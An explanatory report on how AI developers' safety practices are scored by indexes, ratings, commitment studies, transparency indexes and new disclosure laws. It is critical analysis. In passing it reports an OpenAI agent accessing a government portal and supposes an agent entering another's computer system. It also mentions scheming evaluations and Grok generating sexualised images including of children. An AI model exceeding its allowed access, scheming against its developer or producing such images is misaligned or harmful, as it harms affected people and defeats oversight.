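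xAI failed on current harms after its Grok model reportedly produced sexualised images in bulk, including images of children. All nine developers did badly on existential safety, where one reviewer described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### Which changes between editions are real

The index has appeared four times since late 2024. The first edition covered six developers, gave Anthropic a C and failed Meta, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article. The number of indicators rose from 33 in mid-2025 to 35 and then 37. The institute has also added developers, changed the questionnaire and brought in a new reviewer, so a grade can change without any change at the company.

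OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 points, which is too little to mean anything. Meta's score improved, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. It would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell well below that.

xAI is a good test case because its safety framework did not change. It dates from August 2025, so both sets of reviewers were judging the same document, yet its grade for safety frameworks went from D+ to D. Either the reviewers had become a little stricter or the change in the panel moved the average. xAI also skipped the questionnaire, which it had answered for the previous edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted five participants that time too, with xAI in the place that Meta has now taken. Silence costs a developer twice, since it leaves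 reviewers with less evidence and answering the questionnaire is itself one of the 37 indicators.

The lower grades for risk assessment probably reflect stricter marking as well. Six of the eight developers in both editions got a lower grade, although the six indicators were the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+, and the three Chinese developers fell from a D or D+ to an F. So many companies are unlikely to have become worse at testing within seven months. The new questionnaire asked about financial ties between developers and their outside testers, and reviewers complained about such ties. This may explain part of the fall among the highest-graded developers.

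Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the incidents it lists for Meta include a New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty over child safety. That verdict was about Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had asked the court to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. Reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, so nobody outside the panel can work out what Meta would have received on the seven older indicators alone.

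The clearest change in practice is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as its headline finding. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own but now promises only to consider it, depending on what competitors do. The grades do not reflect this change. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

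Both judgements are defensible. Anthropic's newer documents are more detailed, and reviewers gave it credit for definitions, thresholds and outside review. But someone who followed only the grades would think its framework had become stronger and miss that its most important promise had weakened.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers manage risk. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale up to five. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI came last. SaferAI's own account, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, put every company far below the "strong" level, which began at four.

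Safety practice is now scored in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with the reasoning, a suggested improvement and quotations from the framework, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with a score.

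Scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian company, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
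| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The overall ceiling is 51%, exactly the average of the four figures in the last column, so the dimensions appear to count equally. The ceiling is a useful answer to developers who call stricter commitments impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each commitment it counts. But copying competitors would not be enough on risk analysis, where even the best commitments add up to only 28%, partly because no developer scored above 25% on saying how much risk it would accept.

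Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as updated in July 2026, so they are still in use and the December paper no longer gives the latest ones.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024. A reader of his *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) asked for a simpler version that would spread more widely, and Stein-Perlman replied that he expected someone else to produce one soon. The Future of Life Institute published its first index within a year.

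Stein-Perlman released a new scorecard in May 2025. The version that AI Lab Watch (2025) published in July of that year gave these scores to the top three developers:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming (an AI secretly working against its developer) | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
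| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risk | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Because the weights are published, readers can try different ones. Equal weights would give the top three 26%, 20% and 15%, so their order hardly depends on Stein-Perlman's choices. The weights matter more lower down, where Meta beat xAI by 5% to 3% but would tie with it under equal weights. DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, so a reader who cared mainly about those would put DeepMind first.

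AI Lab Watch also ranked DeepMind above OpenAI, the reverse of their order in the December 2025 index. Much of DeepMind's lead came from safety research and planning. The index measures these mostly within existential safety, where both companies got a D.

The project seems to have ended. The institute dates the last update to 15 September 2025, and Stein-Perlman now lists the project under "Previously" on his forum profile. It remains useful as a record of mid-2025, but it does not cover developers' rewrites of their frameworks since then.

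### One framework, two scores

In December 2025, Anthropic's safety framework got a C+ from the index and 34% from SaferAI. Converted linearly to the index's scale, 34% would be 0.34 × 4.3 ≈ 1.46, or a D+. Differences in timing or evidence cannot explain much of this gap. The institute takes its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI, and for the 2026 edition SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings.

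The scores differ mainly in what they compare the framework with. SaferAI reserves 100% for a framework that does everything one might expect from a company in a mature high-risk industry. No AI developer comes close, and a framework that copied every competitor's best commitment would score only 51%. Anthropic's 34% is two-thirds of that, which seems much closer to a C+. The index's reviewers are supposed to apply an absolute standard, but a reviewer who reads nine companies' documents side by side may well grade them partly against each other.

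Fixed weights also make gaps harder to overlook. SaferAI has separate criteria for finding unidentified risks, and most developers score close to zero on them. The index's 2026 evidence records the same gap at Anthropic, whose framework sets out no pre-release steps for discovering new kinds of risk. A reviewer giving one grade to the whole framework can decide that good threat models make up for this gap, whereas SaferAI's calculation still includes the low score in the total.

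SaferAI is also strict about what satisfies a criterion. For example, it wants developers to state the most risk they will accept as both a severity and a probability. Anthropic's newer compliance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. This threshold specifies a severity but no probability, so it does not define the most risk Anthropic will accept.

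Anthropic had replaced the main document before the index's B- in July 2026, so comparing that grade with SaferAI's 34% would mix a difference in method with a difference in the text graded. SaferAI's scores are the better source for learning what a framework commits a company to, because each one is linked to the wording it is based on.

### Objections to the scorecards

Critics can reasonably say that the index's reviewers share one view of AI risk. The institute campaigns on the subject and chose the panel, which includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, both prominent in warning about extreme risks. On one indicator, a company can earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

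The reviewers disagree on some things. One praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, while another thought the whole industry defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly. But the panel appears to include nobody who thinks existential risk is a distraction. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a measure of the reviewers' agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

Leaving out existential safety, the most disputed domain, would raise Anthropic from a C+ to a B-. The ranking would barely change because the bottom six developers all got an F in that domain. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are almost level, could change places. The panel's outlook therefore affects how bad the industry looks much more than how the developers rank.

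The lack of stated weights is a similar problem, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their places under almost any weighting of the domains. Each has at least as good a letter grade as every developer ranked below it in all six domains. Lower places depend more on the weights. Without the domain on current harms, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be about level.

Scorecards also reward companies for publishing documents. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that keeps its careful procedures private can therefore score lower than one that presents itself well in public. The defence of this approach is that outsiders can enforce a published promise. California's law on frontier AI, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its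 own framework. The index also considers some evidence beyond documents. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. SaferAI's ratings use only documents, so they are more open to the objection that they reward publication rather than good practice.

The evidence on Chinese developers is thin. Only Z.ai answered the questionnaire, and the institute's recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are identical. None of the three has published its own framework, so SaferAI's method cannot be applied to them. China also relies more on regulation than on voluntary promises. Developers must register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering services to the public, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The institute explains these rules to its reviewers and has a Chinese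 expert, Yi Zeng, on the panel. It also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier AI. The low grades therefore fairly reflect what these companies have shown about such risks, but they are poor evidence that the companies take fewer precautions overall.

Mistral rejected its last place, saying the framework does not suit a company that releases open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the questionnaire without an answer.

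Mistral is right about some indicators. One measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which no developer can do once the model is on a customer's own computer. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got a C- on current harms, where Mistral got an F. A company that releases open models can also still publish a whistleblowing policy or a plan for severe risks.

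### How the scorecards treat military work

Only the AI Safety Index counts military use in its scores, and it has done so only since July 2026. AI Lab Watch's seven categories don't cover military use, and SaferAI's four dimensions concern how a framework manages catastrophic risk.

The index's indicator for military use combines how much military work a developer does with the policies and safeguards that govern it, so a developer with no military customers could deserve the same mark as one with many customers and strict limits. Readers can't look up that mark separately because it is included in the grade for current harms. If reviewers weigh that domain's nine indicators equally, going from an F to an A on military use adds only 4/54 ≈ 0.07 points to the overall score, compared with a gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI.

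Reviewers also applied the indicator unevenly. According to the institute, they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although the evidence sheets list defence deals for several other companies. They criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link, and Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

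The ranking was not designed to give military work much influence, so its top company's reported link to a strike is less of a contradiction than Krishan (2026) claims in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.

The evidence sheets are more useful than the grade. They give dated military engagements and the latest public position for all nine developers, which makes them the closest thing to an update of the 2020 survey's military coding. They also cover Mistral, which the survey's inclusion rule would probably leave out. Mistral has agreements with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence. It is developing models with Helsing, a European maker of strike drones, to help military systems interpret their surroundings. On the five-level scale above, this would be at least level 4. Its chief executive has said how customers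 use its models is "not our business".

The sheets need the same care as any other secondary source. The OpenAI sheet lists the same $200 million award twice, under June and July 2025. The Google DeepMind sheet notes that Google's 2014 purchase of the company came with terms barring military use of its technology. The 2020 coders did not mention those terms, and later events have made those terms out of date.

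A reader who wants to record both safety practice and military ties should therefore use the safety grades for each domain and the military facts from the sheets and procurement records, and keep the two in separate columns. The overall grade cannot replace either. Microsoft needs its own entry because the index omits it.

Safety scores show no obvious relationship to defence deals. The three developers with the best scores all have confirmed defence deals, but so do xAI and Mistral, which both received failing scores. Nine developers are too few to show whether military work goes with weaker safety practice.

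## Checking what organisations say about themselves

Most of the evidence in the surveys and scorecards comes from the organisations they assess. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that some projects may "recklessly pursue self-interested goals while presenting a responsible, ethical front". Outsiders can seldom prove that kind of deception, but they can more easily document omissions, exaggerations, broken or abandoned promises, and late reports.

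### How self-description goes wrong

The 2020 survey's figures on profit show how much organisations can leave out. Only three of the 45 projects at companies (AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions) stated profit as a goal. Three others (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected it, and about 40 did neither. Some of these, including Graphen and Intelligent Artifacts, were plainly interested in selling AGI as a product. But Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a company may sell things to pay for some other aim, so recoding them all as profit-seeking would be a mistake. A new survey could list each project's legal form and sources of income beside its stated goal so that readers can compare them.

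Exaggeration is easiest to document when a regulator investigates. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia of Toronto and Global Predictions of San Francisco, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Neither was trying to build AGI, but both had much the same incentive to exaggerate as the 39 self-described AGI projects that the 2020 team set aside. Nobody checks the tags on a GitHub page, but the advisers were selling financial services, where false advertising is illegal and regulators check for it.

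A company can also make a sincere promise and not keep it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research into controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share. A survey coder who relied on the announcement would have recorded OpenAI as having a very large safety programme.

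Companies change other promises openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Its published 2026 rewrite dropped that pledge, and the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a careful leader that stops on its own may let a less careful rival win. But a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and competitors' progress is what creates that disadvantage. A coder who correctly recorded the pledge in 2025 would have had an outdated entry a year later, and the same problem affects records of Google's old promise not to build AI for weapons. Surveyors should therefore save a dated copy of every policy they cite.

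Finally, information can arrive late. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal in June 2026, but the government did not receive a report of it until September. A survey that closed in August would have found no public sign of the incident.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and watermarking AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies in four steps:

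1. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves.
2. They collected documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. An AI search tool helped to find some of these. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.
3. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each score.
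4. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The table gives averages for several overlapping groups. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that works on the safety of advanced models.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 53% |
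| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Non-members | 10 | 41% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |

A company earned a point if the team found that it had published evidence of doing what it promised, so the study mostly compares one set of company statements with another. The scores don't directly measure whether the companies kept their word. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, yet a company that protected its model weights well without disclosing it would have scored zero. Full marks would have gone to a company that described good practices, even if it ignored them.

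Some points were also very easy to get. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no audio or images got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it, which makes the scoring more consistent but also generous.

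The study has no baseline either. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much of the 53% resulted from the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have to publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing the action they took on each and whether it was new.

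The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Cohen's kappa gives a less flattering picture. If each scorer awarded about 53% of the points, they would have agreed by chance on 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50 of the cases, so

κ ≈ (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

Agreement was only moderate, even though every question had a yes-or-no answer. The discussions probably improved the final scores, but another team could well have reached noticeably different ones. The 2020 survey's safety codes, which had four categories and looser definitions, may have been even less consistent.

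The paper contains two errors that matter to anyone reusing its figures. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as both 17% and 22.9%, and the lower figure must be right. The 16 companies could score up to three points each, or 48 in total. Eleven scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored two each. An average of 17% means eight points in total, so the remaining two companies, Google and Amazon, scored one each. An average of 22.9% would mean 11 points, which would require Google or Amazon to have full marks, and no company did. The paper also lists Adobe at 36.7%, but the group averages are consistent with its score only if Adobe scored 50%.

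### Promises made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies, eventually 20 of them, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

It is easy to check whether a framework exists. Stelling and colleagues found 12 to score in 2025, all from signatories, which is 60% of those that signed. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, still had none by mid-2026. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, so a yes-or-no check that month could have counted it either way. It planned to update the draft within three months but took until August.

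Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests that most fell far short of what mature industries do. The last part of the promise, to stop when the risk is intolerable, is the most important and the hardest to check, because it applies only when a company faces a model that it cannot make safe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed in Seoul, and all have since weakened or dropped their own commitments to pause. Reserving the right to continue because rivals are continuing seems incompatible with the Seoul promise. A survey should record both the promise and the company's current policy, and note the conflict.

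### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers launched an index in 2023 that measures how much companies disclose about their main models. It does not grade the practices disclosed, so a company can earn a point by openly describing a bad one. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

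| Edition | Companies | Average | Best score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the team collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the team's own search for six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Companies were least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. They disclosed more about tests of abilities and risks, but often too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. A model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is, so its scores may mislead anyone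 who uses them to judge how close a race is.

The fall from 58 to 41 looks dramatic, but the editions are not directly comparable. The team rewrote the indicators in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the bar for several of them. It also added four companies, including both of the lowest scorers. Leaving out xAI and Midjourney raises the 2025 average to about 45.5, so new entrants explain only part of the fall. All six companies for which the paper lists a change since 2024 scored lower:

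- Amazon: down 2 points
- Anthropic: down 5
- Google: down 6
- OpenAI: down 14
- Meta: down 29
- Mistral: down 37

Stricter indicators could easily account for the small declines, but they are a less convincing explanation for the declines at Meta and Mistral, since every company faced the same new indicators. The clearest evidence that disclosure got worse is that individual companies stopped publishing specific information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three most open companies.

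The rise from 2023 to 2024 needs the same caution. In 2024 the team asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. A direct request can therefore get companies to disclose more, but a score also depends partly on how much effort a company puts into answering. In 2025 the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the others.

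The index and the White House study often rate the same company differently. IBM comes first in the index but scored only 53% on the White House commitments, where OpenAI came first. Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Both results can be right, because IBM can be open about its training data without publishing much on insider threats. But "transparent" is too vague a category for a survey unless it specifies the subject.

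Several of the new indicators would be useful in a survey of AGI projects. One is a list of the five largest government contracts for use of the model, which would help researchers code military ties, although a company could hardly list a secret contract. Another is how a company divides its computing power among teams. If OpenAI had published this breakdown in 2024, outsiders could have checked its 20% promise without relying on unnamed sources.

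The third edition appears to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) describes it as current and warns about the changed criteria. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study, so the two are less independent of each other than they may seem. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team finalised the index's scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

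### Asking people directly

Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend interviewing people who work on AGI to get beyond published statements. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did something similar a year after the first White House commitments, when she asked the seven original signatories what they had done. All except Inflection replied. She found good evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less of sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues reached broadly the same conclusions from documents, which suggests that official answers to a journalist may add little to what a company has already published.

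Confidential questions might reveal more. In spring 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based in Oxford, surveyed experts on what AGI developers should do about safety. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), they invited 92 people and received 51 responses (55.4%), 25 of them from people who worked at AGI developers. Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

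On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deploying a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. Staff at AGI developers were more supportive (an average score of 1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16).

Non-response could not overturn the strongest of these results. If 50 of the 51 respondents favoured outside audits and all 41 non-respondents opposed them, 50 of the 92 people invited (54%) would still be in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. Schuett and colleagues picked people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they already knew. People who think AGI risk is a distraction were unlikely to be invited. The results are good evidence of agreement within one professional community in 2023,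 but not of what AI researchers in general thought.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording also raised the level of agreement. It is easy to agree that developers should commission audits if nobody specifies who pays, what the auditor sees or what happens after a bad result. The researchers regard broad support as a starting point for working out the details.

Company staff were sometimes less enthusiastic than other respondents about practices that would limit their company's freedom. Respondents from AGI developers rated pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 among the others. They rated notifying a government before deploying a powerful model 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few respondents both could be due to chance. However, they are consistent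 with what later happened to the pledges to pause.

GovAI asked what developers *should* do, which is the main limitation of its results for a survey of projects. The answers were also anonymous, which probably made people more candid but means nobody can link them to a particular company. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could find no public information on whether developers had emergency response plans, although their respondents strongly supported having them.

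Interviews about actual conduct would have selection problems of their own. Current employees may be loyal or afraid for their jobs, and people who have left may hold grudges. Some cannot speak freely. Until May 2024, for instance, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. An interviewer can reduce these problems by asking narrow factual questions, such as the date outside testers first had access to a model, and by asking current staff, former staff and the testers the same questions. If all three groups give the same date, their different motives matter much less.

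### What the law makes developers disclose

Compulsory disclosure gives a company less choice over what it reports and when. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that applies to developers of general-purpose AI.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Developers above the same threshold with annual revenue over $500 million |
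| What | Technical documentation and a summary of training data | A report on each new model and any critical safety incidents | A safety framework, safety incidents and a registration statement |
| Extra duties | Risk assessment and incident reports for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A safety framework and risk summaries from developers with revenue over $500 million | – |
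| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What is public | The summary of training data | Safety frameworks and model reports | Safety frameworks |
| From when | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 for most duties |

In late 2026, the European and Californian duties are in force, but most of New York's are not. The EU gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

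California's SB 53 does the most to make company statements more reliable. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. A statement in a safety framework is therefore more reliable than the same statement in a blog post. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

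New York's registration requirement could help researchers find projects, because a developer has to file a statement with the state that includes information on its ownership. For large companies, this comes close to the official register that the GCRI researchers lacked. The requirement would not cover most of the 72 projects on their list, which had neither the computing power nor the revenue to qualify. Whatever it was building, Safe Superintelligence would also stay below the revenue threshold as long as it had no product to sell.

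Deadlines for reporting incidents address delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only to certain events. California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or that show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent got into someone else's computer system and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

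Much of what governments receive also stays confidential. Under EU rules, developers give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and to companies that build products on their models. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A surveyor may learn how many serious incidents there were without learning which organisations were involved.

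The laws are least useful for checking military ties. The EU's Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though a company that also sells the same model to civilians still has duties under the Act for that model. California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security. None of the three laws requires developers to list their military customers, so surveyors still need procurement records and court documents to identify them.

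### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

None of these three laws requires every large developer to undergo a regular outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 addresses that gap. An auditor with access to internal records could compare a safety framework with what staff did, which readers of published documents cannot do. For example, they could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised to run before release, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

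Developers also promised in 2026 to accept outside audits and to embed evaluators inside their companies. An embedded evaluator works alongside the staff and could see a model during training, long before an annual audit. This might prevent late outside testing, which the Future of Life Institute reported at OpenAI. But an evaluator who shares an office with the developers and depends on them for access may find it harder to criticise them.

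A promise of outside evaluation is weak evidence that any evaluation has begun. A coder should record the arrangement as "promised" until the evaluator's name, a start date and the terms of access are available. Earlier experience is a reason to be strict. In 2023 nearly all of GovAI's respondents supported outside audits, half of them from the companies that would have had to arrange them, but at the end of 2025 Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators assess their models before deployment.

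An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it and whether it can publish its findings. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, the year before the company collapsed. An AI evaluator that relies on one developer for most of its income would face the same pressure. If the developer can also veto the evaluator's report, a favourable report is weak evidence, because the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

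### One claim, four kinds of source

A coder who wants to verify that outside experts tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 could consult four kinds of source.

1. **Company page.** OpenAI published a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, when it released o1. The card describes tests by Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for signs of scheming. This gives the coder a named tester to check with, but it is still OpenAI's own account.
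2. **Contract or filing.** In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, announced an agreement with OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Wang and colleagues accepted this agreement as evidence that OpenAI shares information with the government. It establishes that the institute could test o1, but not that it did.
3. **Independent test.** The American institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on o1 about two weeks after the release. They had tested its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development before the public could use it. This is the best evidence of the four, because the testers themselves describe what they did. They had limited time, however, and their report was not an approval of the model.
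4. **Legal disclosure.** There is none for o1, because SB 53 took effect more than a year later. When a large developer releases a new frontier model now, it has to publish how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A coder could compare that statement with the evaluators' own reports and ask about any difference.

The coder can record the claim as confirmed for o1, with the joint report as the main source. The entry should specify "before public release" because none of these sources establishes that the outsiders finished before OpenAI's own staff began using the model, or that a bad result would have stopped the launch.
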